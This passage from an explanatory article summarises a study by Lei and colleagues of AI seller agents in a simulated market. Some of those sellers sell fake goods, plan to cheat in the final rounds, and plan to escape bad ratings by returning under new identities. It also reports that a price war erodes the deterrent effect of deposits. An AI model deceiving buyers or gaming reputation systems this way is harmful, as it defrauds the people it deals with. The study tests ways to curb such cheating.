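| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

With warrants, fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides earned more. These are averages of only five runs per version, all with one older model, and the number of fakes varied widely between runs. But the drop is what the incentives would predict, and Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which warrants also reduced cheating.

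When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller intended to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer hurt. About 63% planned to escape a poor reputation by returning under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas. Unlike ratings, a deposit works as well in the last round as in the first.

Lei and colleagues also put sellers under financial pressure through messages about higher platform fees, debts or a price war. Under the first two pressures, sellers in the market with warrants sold an average of one fake or none per run. During the price war they sold 8.0, nearly as many as the 9.8 in the ratings-only market. Sellers could talk to one another in these runs but not in the main experiment, which also had no added pressure. Even with ratings alone, they sold far fewer fakes than in the main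 experiment. Warrants can therefore lose most of their deterrent effect, but these runs do not show how much of the change came from the pressure itself.
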